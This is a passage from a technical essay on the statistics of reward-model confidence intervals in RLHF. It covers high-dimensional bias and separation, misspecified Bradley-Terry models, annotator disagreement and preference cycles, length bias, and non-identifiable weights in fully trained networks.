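At a ratio of features to comparisons of 0.06, the classical results are only slightly off. With $R^2 = 5$, the weights are about 9% too large and their standard deviation is about 14% above the classical value. With a weaker signal, $R = 1$, these figures fall to about 7% and 11%. The dependence between comparisons from the same conversation is probably a bigger problem for this head, since it could by itself lower coverage to 87%. At a ratio of 0.2 the dimension matters a great deal, mostly because the inflated weights put the centre of the interval in the wrong place. This error is largest for pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

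### When no finite estimate exists

With enough features, some set of weights will rank the preferred answer higher in every training comparison. Statisticians call such data separated. Scaling up those weights always makes every observed label more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum at any finite weights. Software still returns weights, but their size depends on when the optimizer stopped.

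Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the ratio at which this happens. Let $V = D/R$ be the preferred answer's true advantage in standard deviations, and let $Z$ be an independent standard normal variable. The threshold is

$$\kappa^*(R) = \min_t\, E\big[\max(Z - tV,\, 0)^2\big].$$

In large samples, a finite estimate almost certainly exists when $p/n$ is below $\kappa^*$ and almost certainly does not when $p/n$ is above it. The change happens within a band whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Simulations with 4,000 observations closely match the predicted curve.

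If the labels are coin flips, the threshold is one half, so 2,048 features need at least 4,096 comparisons. A stronger signal lowers the threshold, because predictable labels are easier to separate. For $R^2 = 5$ the formula gives about 0.325, so the same head would need about 6,300 comparisons. The application has 33,845 comparisons, well above this number, but a team that trained a separate head for each annotator or language could easily have too few.

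Sur and Candès also use the threshold to estimate the unknown signal strength $R$. They fit the model on smaller and smaller random subsets of the data, note the size at which the data become separable, and find the value of $R$ that places the threshold at that size. In the example with slope 1.499, this method estimated the slope as 1.511. Dividing the fitted weights by 1.511 removed nearly all of the bias.

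### Older conditions and what they protect

Statisticians had already studied models whose number of parameters grows, but with $p/n$ tending to zero. Sur and Candès cite earlier proofs that the classical normal approximation holds if $p^2/n$ tends to zero, and that the chi-square approximation for the likelihood-ratio test holds if $p^{3/2}/n$ tends to zero. The table applies these conditions to the application and to the reward models from the first section, counting only the parameters in the head.

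| Reward head | Features | Comparisons | $p/n$ | $p^{3/2}/n$ | $p^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Lu and Sun's application | 2,048 | 33,845 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 124 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 4,096 | 80,000 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 210 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 8,192 | 80,000 | 0.10 | 9.3 | 839 |
| WorldPM, largest | 8,192 | 15 million | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, largest | 4,096 | 26 million | 0.00016 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

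The coverage calculated above was 90% to 94%, even though the value is 124 and the condition requires something near zero. This is possible because the condition applies to every quantity one could compute from the weights, and some are much more sensitive than the reward difference in a typical pair.

The overall scale of the rewards is the most sensitive quantity. Its bias is proportional to $p/n$, while its standard error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and does not depend on $p$. Their ratio therefore grows like $p/\sqrt{n}$, which stays small only if $p^2/n$ does. In the application, with $R^2 = 5$, the scale would be 9% too large and its standard error about 1%. The bias is eight standard errors, so a 95% interval for the scale would practically never contain the true value. Even for a head trained on 26 million comparisons, the bias is about half a standard error, and coverage is about 92%.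 The reward difference in a single pair has a much larger standard error, so the same 9% bias reduces its coverage much less.

Chen and Mazumdar reach a similar conclusion from error rates for finite samples. They separate the direction of the weight vector, which determines how the head ranks answers, from its length, which determines how confident the head's predictions are. The maximum likelihood estimate recovers the direction about as well as any method could, with an error of order $\sqrt{p/(nR)}$. Its error in the length is of order $\sqrt{R^3/n} + R^2p/n$, up to logarithmic factors. No method can avoid the first term. The second appears to be the upward bias. Simulations match the predicted size of this bias, but Chen and Mazumdar have not proved that it must be this large in every finite sample. They also construct an estimator whose error lacks the second term. The bias therefore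 matters little to a developer who only ranks answers, but it does matter to one who reads rewards as win probabilities.

Two ways of correcting the scale give different answers. Dividing by $\alpha = 1.09$ makes the estimated reward difference in any pair right on average. But the fitted differences also contain noise, which makes them more spread out than the true ones. In the application, their standard deviation would be 2.55 instead of 2.24. A developer who wants accurate win probabilities should therefore shrink them further. Chen and Mazumdar show that keeping the fitted direction and refitting only the scale on new comparisons gives a scale below the true one. Here the standard deviation of the differences would be about 1.99, which means dividing the fitted rewards by 1.28.

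The condition on $p^{3/2}/n$ matters for a test of all the weights at once. If every weight is zero, the multiplier for each weight is roughly 1 plus the ratio of features to comparisons. Adding the weights one by one then shifts the total by about $p^2/(2n)$. The chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom has standard deviation $\sqrt{2p}$, so the shift is negligible only if $p^{3/2}/n$ is small. With 2,048 features and 33,845 comparisons, the shift is 62 and the standard deviation is 64, so a test at the 5% level would wrongly reject in about a quarter of datasets. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that, with normal features and no signal, the chi-square approximation holds if and only if $p^{3/2}/n$ tends to zero.

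### Correlated features

These results assume independent normal features, but the features of a language model are correlated and not normal. Correlation is easier to handle than non-normality. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extends the theory to normal features with any invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A linear change of variables makes correlated normal features independent and leaves every fitted probability unchanged, so the slope, the spread and the separation threshold stay the same for a given $R$. Correlation only affects how precisely the data determine each direction.

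Their theorem also gives a replacement for the Wald interval. For the reward difference between two answers with feature difference $\Delta h$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\hat w^\top \Delta h \;\pm\; 1.96\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{\Delta h^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta h}{n}}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the feature differences. The inverse of the sample covariance is too large when $p/n$ is not small, so one multiplies it by $1 - p/n$. In a typical pair from the application with an estimated difference of 2.18, the ordinary interval would run from 0.78 to 3.58 and the corrected one from 0.66 to 3.34. The two have nearly the same width, and the correction mostly moves the interval towards zero.

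Zhao and colleagues tested such intervals for single weights, with 4,000 observations and 800 correlated features. When the unknowns were estimated, the 95% intervals covered the true value 94.8% of the time for one weight and 95.0% of the time on average across all weights. Classical p-values for a weight whose true value was zero were below 5% in 10.7% of datasets.

### Features that are not normal

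Results of this kind often hold for many distributions besides the normal, a property called universality. The evidence for it here comes from simulations. Sur and Candès replaced the normal features with independent genetic markers with values 0, 1 and 2, and the slope was again 1.499. Zhao and colleagues simulated correlated markers, with 1,454 features and 5,000 observations, and their intervals again had the intended coverage. Both teams expect the theory to hold for features without heavy tails.

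Neither tested features from a language model, and their results might not carry over if a few of those features take extreme values or if most comparisons vary in only a few directions. Chardon and colleagues show that universality cannot hold for all features. They study the log-likelihood ratio between the best fit and the true weights. For normal features, the value that this ratio exceeds with probability $\delta$ is at most of order $p + \log(1/\delta)$. In the worst case over all sets of features, it is of order $p\log(en/p) + \log(1/\delta)$, and they construct features for which the extra factor of $\log(en/p)$ is unavoidable.

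The worst-case bound yields a confidence set that needs no assumption about the features. It contains all weight vectors whose log-likelihood is within $p\log(en/p) + \log(1/\delta)$ of the maximum. The set is valid in finite samples and even for separated data, although the labels must be independent and follow the logistic model. However, the set can be too large to be useful. For the application, the permitted gap is about 7,800, compared with about 1,080 under the chi-square approximation. If $R = 1$, setting every weight to zero would lower the log-likelihood by only about 4,200. The set would then include a model in which all answers are equally good, so it would be useless for comparing them.

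The simulation with real features and simulated labels, which would partially test Liu, Lu and Sun's intervals, would also be a more direct check here. Researchers could compare the slope and spread of the refitted weights with the solutions of the three equations.

### Penalties and effective dimension

The other part of the objection is that developers rarely compute an exact maximum likelihood estimate. They often add a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, or stop training early, which has a similar effect. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) extends the three equations to ridge penalties. A larger penalty lowers both the slope $\alpha$ and the noise, and some intermediate value minimises the total error. The penalised estimate exists even when the data are separated.

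A penalty reduces the number of parameters that the data effectively determine. Suppose we add $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss, and let $i_1, \dots, i_p$ be the eigenvalues of the average information matrix. The effective dimension is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{i_j}{i_j + \mu}.$$

A direction counts as almost one parameter if it has much more information than $\mu$, and as almost none if it has much less. Salehi and colleagues' third equation reflects the same idea, since the average leverage is $p/n$ without a penalty and lower with one.

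Suppose the eigenvalues for 2,048 features fall off as $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on, relative to the largest, and $\mu$ is 1% of the largest. The effective dimension is then 306. With $n = 33{,}845$ comparisons, the ratio of effective dimension to $n$ is 0.009 instead of 0.06, and the square of the effective dimension divided by $n$ is 2.8 instead of 124. Correlation between features makes the eigenvalues unequal, but without a penalty the effective dimension is still 2,048, which is why covariance does not appear in Zhao and colleagues' slope and threshold.

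The penalty also biases the estimate, so using the effective dimension does not make the classical interval valid. To a first approximation, the estimate in direction $j$ is centred on a fraction $i_j/(i_j+\mu)$ of the true weight. In the example, that fraction is one half for the 100th direction and under 5% for the last. If two answers differ mainly in directions that the penalty has shrunk, an interval based on the variance alone can be narrow and still miss the true reward difference. Dividing by a single slope cannot correct this, because each direction shrinks by a different amount. Salehi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming independent features with equal variances, so that every direction shrinks equally. With correlated features, the change of variables no longer works because it changes the penalty.

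So even the sign of the error in Liu, Lu and Sun's application is uncertain. If their training stopped well short of the maximum in directions with little information, the weights there would be too small instead of too large.

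## When the preference model is wrong

The corrections for a large number of features still assume that a Bradley-Terry model with some set of true weights generated the labels. If it did not, the model is misspecified, and there are no true weights for a confidence interval to contain. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, worked out what the estimate converges to in that case and how much it varies.

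### The limit and the sandwich variance

When the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the pseudo-true parameter $\theta^*$, the value that maximises the expected log-likelihood under the actual distribution of the data.

Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, a course handout, shows how little of the classical proof has to change. The expected slope of the log-likelihood is still zero at $\theta^*$, because $\theta^*$ is a maximum, and the central limit theorem still applies to the slope. But the variance of the slope no longer equals the curvature, so the information matrix $I$ cannot stand for both. Two matrices replace it, where $\ell_1$ is the log-likelihood of a single comparison:

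$$V = \text{Var}\big[\nabla \ell_1(\theta^*)\big], \qquad J = -E\big[\nabla^2 \ell_1(\theta^*)\big], \qquad \sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*) \to N\big(0,\; J^{-1} V J^{-1}\big).$$

Statisticians call $J^{-1}VJ^{-1}$ the sandwich variance because $V$ sits between two copies of $J^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $V = J = I$, so the variance reduces to the classical $I^{-1}$.

For a reward head, both matrices are easy to estimate:

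$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta h_i \Delta h_i^\top, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)^2\,\Delta h_i \Delta h_i^\top.$$

The first uses the variance that the model predicts for each label, and the second uses the model's squared error. If annotators contributed several comparisons each, adding up each annotator's slopes before squaring also allows for dependence between those comparisons. The theorem still requires a fixed number of parameters, though. With only 17 comparisons per weight, overfitting makes the errors on the training labels, and therefore $\hat V$, somewhat too small.

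The sandwich variance corrects the interval's width but doesn't change its target, $\theta^*$. A 95% interval built this way contains $\theta^*$ in about 95% of large datasets, even if $\theta^*$ isn't what the developer wanted to know. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, object to the common practice of switching to the sandwich formula and otherwise continuing as before. If the classical and sandwich formulas give clearly different standard errors, the model is wrong, and they think it is very optimistic to assume that the error affects only the standard errors.

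### Three answers and two groups of annotators

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. For each comparison, a randomly chosen annotator sees one of the three pairs, picked uniformly at random.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation that makes this case easy to solve. When the slope of the log-likelihood is zero, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 70%, because it beats A 40% of the time and C every time. C wins 20%. The rewards that reproduce these averages put A 1.24 above C and B 1.55 above C, so B scores higher than A although most annotators prefer A to B. The table gives the standard errors for 3,000 comparisons.

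| Pair | Actual share | Fitted share | Fitted reward difference | Classical standard error | Sandwich standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 40% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 1.24 | 0.061 | 0.068 |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 1.55 | 0.064 | 0.053 |

The sandwich interval for B's advantage over A runs from 0.19 to 0.42, even though most annotators reject ranking B above A. More data would only narrow the interval around the same ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, it would run from 0.29 to 0.32.

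The two standard errors for B and A differ by only 2%, so comparing them would reveal little of the misfit. The misfit is obvious from the raw counts, since the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and the actual rate is 40%. But this check needs many comparisons of the same pair, because a single label cannot show that a predicted probability of 58% is wrong. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that developers usually compare each answer with just one other, once.

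Ranking B first is defensible because nobody ranks it last. But the developer never chose this compromise, and the interval does not show that one was made.

### The same annotators with different comparisons

If the developer collects only comparisons between A and B, A wins 60% of them and its reward is 0.41 higher than B's. The order has reversed, although the annotators' preferences have not changed. If the remaining comparisons are split equally between the other pairs, the order switches when exactly half of all comparisons are between A and B.

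The language model that writes the answers strongly affects this mix. If it generates both answers in each pair independently, the fitted reward ranks B first when more than a fifth of its answers are like C, and A first when fewer are. A newer language model that writes fewer bad answers could therefore reverse the order of the two good answers, A and B.

How the labels are processed also matters. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority vote. In this example, every remaining label would favour A over B, A over C and B over C, so A would rank first. The data would also be separated, so no finite estimate would exist.

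Near-duplicate answers have a similar effect, because each copy counts as another opponent. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) demonstrated this by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original set gave its highest average reward to romantic descriptions. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions of art came first. The simulated annotators' tastes had not changed, and the researchers say that both datasets were large enough to rule out chance as the only explanation. They built the example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often duplicates matter in real datasets.

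They also propose a remedy, which is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Two near-duplicates then split one weight between them. In the Paris test, this kept average rewards roughly the same with and without duplicates. The limit still depends on a design choice, but the choice is now explicit because the developer has to pick a measure of distance and a space of possible answers.

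### Hidden context

Disagreement between annotators is one example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Other examples are the instructions an annotator followed and momentary errors of judgement. The paper proves that if the rewards can take any value and all pairs are equally likely, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

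The Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. In one of their examples, a chatbot advising students on paying for college can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of annotators have high incomes and always prefer the answer without the grant, that answer's reward is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ higher in a direct comparison. The gap is the same whether the other 20% find the information mildly useful or cannot afford college without the grant.

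Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a harmless case. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each answer's value, the fitted order generally matches the order of average values. Random slips by annotators may fit this description, but conflicts of values do not, because they affect some answers much more than others.

Their experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then checked whether each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

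| Training labels | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model prefers the harmful answer a quarter of the time, although half of its labels came from people told to avoid harm. The reward models are old, but the mechanism does not depend on their size.

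Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that output a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in reward when the models were trained on helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels and only 53% with both. The drop revealed the conflict between the two sets of labels, even though the models were not given the instruction behind each label. In another version, scoring answers by the lowest 1% of the distribution instead of the mean cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Unlike a standard error, the spread of these distributions describes disagreement, which remains however many comparisons developers collect.

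Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction a developer can lose in this way. They let each user follow a personal Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 multiplied by a constant $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, then for every method there is some population in which the best answer is worth at least

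$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times as much on average as what the method selects. At $\beta = 5$ this is 2.5. For large $\beta$, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this limit, even without any constraint on how far training can move the language model. With such a constraint, it can grow exponentially in $\beta$. These are worst cases, so they do not predict the loss in a typical population. But they hold with unlimited data, where every classical interval has zero width.

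### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no reward can reproduce it. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are equal. More data narrows the confidence interval for every reward difference around zero, exactly as it would if annotators were indifferent between the answers.

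*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that some reward can match all majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Even when such a reward exists, maximum likelihood may not find it. The earlier example with two groups has no cycle, and the order A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, but the fitted model puts B first.

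They also prove that when at least three annotators rank answers according to a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. Most triples of answers would still not be cyclic. If three annotators rank three answers completely at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. Ten answers contain 120 triples, so about seven would be cyclic on average. Completely random rankings are also consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, because every pair splits evenly across the whole population, as it would if all answers had equal rewards. The cycles appear only in the majority votes of a small panel.

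Cycles are easier to find in the judgements of language models, which supply many of the labels in the largest datasets. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes models that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A over repeated comparisons. It suggests that a model may switch between several orderings, each internally consistent. If so, even a dataset labelled by a single language model has hidden context.

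Models that give each answer several numbers instead of one can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested two kinds of these models on sets of four answers, in which one answer beat the other three and those three formed a cycle. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned which answer was best. It then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle. A model that gives each answer a single number can get at most two of the three cyclic pairs right, which would limit its accuracy to 83% if all six pairs were equally common. But the cycles came from combining existing ratings of different qualities, so the experiment does not show how common cycles are in human comparisons.

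A developer can also train a language model on predicted win probabilities instead of a reward. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. In the two-group example it would choose A, and in the three-group example it would produce each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case loss matches their lower limit for large $\beta$. But this method has no reward to put an interval around, and the uncertainty that matters is in the win probabilities.

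### Length and style

Annotators' preference for long or polished answers can distort rewards even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and that this preference adds to the difference in quality. The model then learns a bonus of 0.41 for being longer, so a shorter answer whose quality is higher by 0.3 loses 53% of its comparisons with longer ones. The model correctly predicts what annotators choose, so its fitted probabilities are right, $V$ equals $J$, and it passes every test for misspecification. The error comes from treating annotators' choices as a measure of quality.

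If longer answers also tend to contain more useful material, the comparisons alone cannot show whether annotators reward padding or substance, because both preferences affect the labels in the same way. A developer could measure the effect of padding directly by lengthening answers without adding content and asking annotators to compare the two versions. With a thousand such pairs, the developer could estimate the padded version's win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

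A reward head with too few features can also create a length bias that no annotator has. Suppose everyone ranks a 400-word answer first, a 200-word answer second and a 220-word answer last, for reasons unrelated to length. If length is the head's only feature and all pairs are equally common, the best fit adds 3.63 to the score for every 200 words. The 220-word answer then scores 0.36 more than the 200-word answer, although every annotator prefers the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues present a general theorem that, for Bradley-Terry and many other losses, there are features and populations for which a linear head reverses a unanimous preference. A head with thousands of features has more freedom, but it must still score all prompts and answers with the same weights.

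### When the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton defend reward models on the grounds that a developer choosing the best of several answers only needs to rank them correctly. Any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same ranking, so the preference probabilities need not be logistic. They assume that every answer has one true value and that annotators pick the better of two answers at least half the time, and more often as the gap in value grows. A model that agrees with as many labels as possible should then tend to agree with the true ranking. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to train such a model. Sun, Shen and Ton propose another, an ordinary classifier that predicts from one answer at a time whether it won its comparison, and compare the two in more than 12,000 training runs.

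If only the shape of the probability curve is wrong, rewards that can take any value still come out in the right order. For example, this happens when the true curve is normal instead of logistic, because better answers still have higher average win rates.

The example with two groups violates the assumption about annotators. If the true order is A, B, C, the gap between A and C is the largest, so annotators should agree on that pair most often. Yet only 60% of annotators prefer A to C, while all of them prefer B to C. If B is truly better than A, most annotators are wrong about that pair. No true order fits the assumption, because the two groups want different things.

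The formal guarantee is also hard to use. Sun and colleagues give a lower bound on the share of pairs a model orders correctly, based on how often it agrees with the labels. Even in the most favourable case, this bound exceeds one half only if the model agrees with more than 98.4% of labels. On HH-RLHF, human annotators agree with one another about 63% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of reward differences, not just the order of the rewards. The standard training objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If three answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with a multiplier of 1 in the exponent, the best answer appears 67% of the time after training. Raising its reward to 4 keeps the order the same but increases that share to 94%. If the only defence of a wrong preference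 model is that it orders answers correctly, a confidence interval for a reward difference supports at most a conclusion about the difference's sign.

### Richer models of annotators

Another response is to model the disagreement. Liu, Lu and Sun's annotator model lets reliability vary between annotators but assigns everyone the same reward, so it cannot describe the two groups. Since both groups prefer B to C, both must have positive reliability under this model, and they would then also have to agree about A and C.

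Separate rewards for each group solve this if the developer knows who belongs to which group. Otherwise, the data must at least link comparisons by the same person. With one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one that is evenly split between strong supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a model where rewards are linear in known features, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of types under mild structural conditions. The PRISM data that Liu, Lu and Sun used record which participant gave each score, so comparisons by the same person can be linked.

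Splitting the data makes separation a risk again. If Liu, Lu and Sun divided their comparisons equally among five groups, each group would have about 6,800, barely above the threshold of about 6,300 for their head at $R^2 = 5$. The groups could share some weights, but only if we assume they agree about the corresponding features.

Even with a good reward for each group, the developer has to decide how to combine the rewards. A simple average favours groups whose members choose more consistently, because consistent choices produce larger Bradley-Terry rewards. The developer could rescale the rewards first, but comparisons alone do not show how much a point of reward in one group is worth in another.

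## Training every weight and the loss of a usable information matrix

The intervals so far apply to a reward head on frozen features. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, and the information matrix in the classical theorem then has billions of rows. The theorem also requires this matrix to be invertible, which Liu, Lu and Sun assume for their reward head. In a fully trained network the matrix is not invertible, and collecting more comparisons does not change that.

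### More weights than comparisons

For a network with weights $\theta$, the information in a comparison depends on the gradient of the reward difference. Over the whole dataset it adds up to

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\, g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta\big[r(x_i, y_{i1}) - r(x_i, y_{i2})\big].$$

For a head on frozen features, $g_i$ is the feature difference $\Delta h_i$. Each comparison carries information about only one direction in the space of weights, so each term in the sum has rank one and $F$ has rank at most $n$.

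Suppose a developer trains 7 billion weights on 62,000 comparisons. The comparisons provide information about at most 62,000 independent directions in weight space, and none about the other 99.999% or more. Moving the weights slightly along one of these other directions doesn't change any reward difference in the training data, to a first approximation.

Measurements on language models also show very flat loss surfaces. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, estimated the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model predicting the next word. Less than a billionth of the directions had clearly nonzero curvature. In one run, the estimated curvature for all the others was about 0.000001, too close to the limits of numerical precision to distinguish from zero. Whether it is exactly zero matters in theory, because enough data would eventually determine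 the parameters along a nearly flat direction but never along an exactly flat one.

### Different weights, same rewards

Exactly flat directions exist because different weights can compute the same function. The smallest example is a network with two weights in a row,

$$r = a \cdot b \cdot x,$$

where $x$ is the number of worked examples in an answer. The 400 comparisons in the first worked example gave an estimate of 0.847 for the reward per worked example, which is now the product $ab$. The weights $a = 1$, $b = 0.847$ fit the data exactly as well as $a = 2$, $b = 0.4235$. The information matrix is

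$$F = 84\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its determinant is zero for all values of $a$ and $b$. The flat direction is $(a, -b)$: raising $a$ by 1% and lowering $b$ by 1% leaves the product almost unchanged. With 100 times as many comparisons, every entry would be 100 times larger and the determinant would still be zero.

Large networks have many such symmetries. In a layer with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) shows that the problem these symmetries cause for normal approximations grows with network size.

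If $ab$ is not zero, treating $w = ab$ as the only parameter easily fixes the problem. If annotators do not care about worked examples, the true product is zero, and the correct weights form two crossing lines, $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. The matrix has rank one everywhere on these lines except where they cross, at $a = b = 0$. The problem is worse there because every entry of the matrix is zero, so the quadratic term in the classical proof's approximation vanishes.

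The estimated weights are then far from normally distributed. With 400 coin-flip labels, the estimate $\hat w$ of $ab$ is still roughly normal with a standard error of 0.1. Gradient descent with small steps keeps $a^2 - b^2$ nearly constant, so from a small random start it ends with $a$ and $b$ both about $\sqrt{|\hat w|}$ in size. The median size of $a$ is 0.26 with 400 labels and 0.08 with 40,000, so a hundred times more data shrinks the error by a factor of about 3, instead of the 10 that classical theory predicts. The limiting distribution of $a$ also has zero density at the true value.

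Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, studied a similar model, in which $a$ multiplies a list of weights $b$. They found that the classical error formula fails even when the true parameters are not exactly zero, if they are too close to zero for the data to tell the difference. The expected prediction error of a Bayesian fit can be larger than the formula gives if $b$ has two or three weights, but it is always smaller if $b$ has four or more.

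### What replaces the parameter count

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for models like these. The theory starts from the volume of weight space where the expected loss is close to its minimum. Let $K(\theta)$ be the expected loss at $\theta$ minus that minimum. The share of weight space where $K(\theta) < \varepsilon$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient, and it equals $d/2$ in a classical model with $d$ parameters.

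In the two-weight network with a true product of zero, $K$ is proportional to $a^2b^2$ near the optimum, and the learning coefficient is 1/2. If both weights range from −1 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the classical condition $a^2 + b^2 < \varepsilon$ holds in 0.008% of that square, while $a^2b^2 < \varepsilon$ holds in 5.6% of it. The coefficient is also 1/2 when the true product is not zero, as expected for a model with one effective parameter.

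A Bayesian fit that averages predictions over the posterior distribution of the weights has an expected excess loss of about $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $n$ is the number of comparisons. For the two-weight network with 400 comparisons, that is 0.00125, half of what we would predict from its number of weights. This helps explain why a network can have very many weights and still predict well.

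The quantity $\lambda/n$ is an average over all comparisons, so it does not give a confidence interval for one answer's reward. Maximum likelihood also behaves differently from Bayesian averaging. Suppose a neuron contributes nothing to the true reward, so its correct outgoing weight is zero. Its incoming weights can then have any value, and training will move them to the values that best fit the noise. If they could select any one of 20 unrelated features, a classical 5% test would wrongly reject a zero outgoing weight in 64% of datasets ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). In Watanabe's general formula, the excess loss likewise depends on the maximum of a random function over all the optimal weights.

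*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimates a local version of $\lambda$ for a trained transformer by sampling weights around the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The user must choose how close the samples stay to the trained weights.

### Are the rewards determined anyway?

Weights matter only for the rewards they produce, so their indeterminacy may be harmless as long as the data determine the rewards. This holds in the two-weight network, where every pair of weights with the same product gives the same rewards, and the interval for the reward of one more worked example is still 0.63 to 1.06. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* points out more generally that a network's behaviour can converge to the truth even where its weights have no normal limit. Some theorems build on this and do not refer to the weights at all.

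Whether the reply works for two new answers depends on $g_*$, the gradient of the difference between their rewards. If $g_*$ is a linear combination of the training gradients, any small change in the weights that leaves the training differences unchanged also leaves the new one unchanged, and statisticians call the new difference estimable. Otherwise, some change in the weights alters the new difference but none of the training differences.

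All gradients in the two-weight network are multiples of $(b, a)$, so every new pair passes the test when the product $ab$ is not zero. Now suppose the network has a third weight $c$ for the number of sources cited, $z$, so that $r = abx + cz$, and the two answers in every training pair cite the same number of sources. A new pair whose answers cite different numbers of sources fails the test, and more comparisons of the same kind as the training pairs would not help.

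In a large network, most new pairs probably fail in this strict sense. If small changes in the weights could shift the 62,000 training reward differences in any combination, the training gradients are linearly independent. Each training comparison would then fail the test if we left it out and used the others as data. A new pair from the same source would probably fail too.

The share of the gradient that lies outside the span matters more than whether any of it does. A gradient pointing in a random direction would lie almost entirely outside, but similar answers have similar gradients, so the real share could be much smaller. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) used this idea to score a prediction's reliability by the length of its gradient's component in low-curvature directions. On each of four small datasets, they trained 20 networks from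 different random starts and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.87 between the score and the networks' disagreement. The score can flag unreliable predictions, but it has no natural scale, so it cannot set the width of an interval. Nobody appears to have measured it for a large reward model.

Training still gives a definite reward to an answer that fails the test. In the example with sources, the gradient for $c$ is always zero, so gradient descent leaves $c$ at its starting value. Refitting from the same start on new comparisons of the same kind would always give the same estimate of $c$, the value of a source. That estimate would be wrong unless the starting value happened to be right.

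### What damping adds

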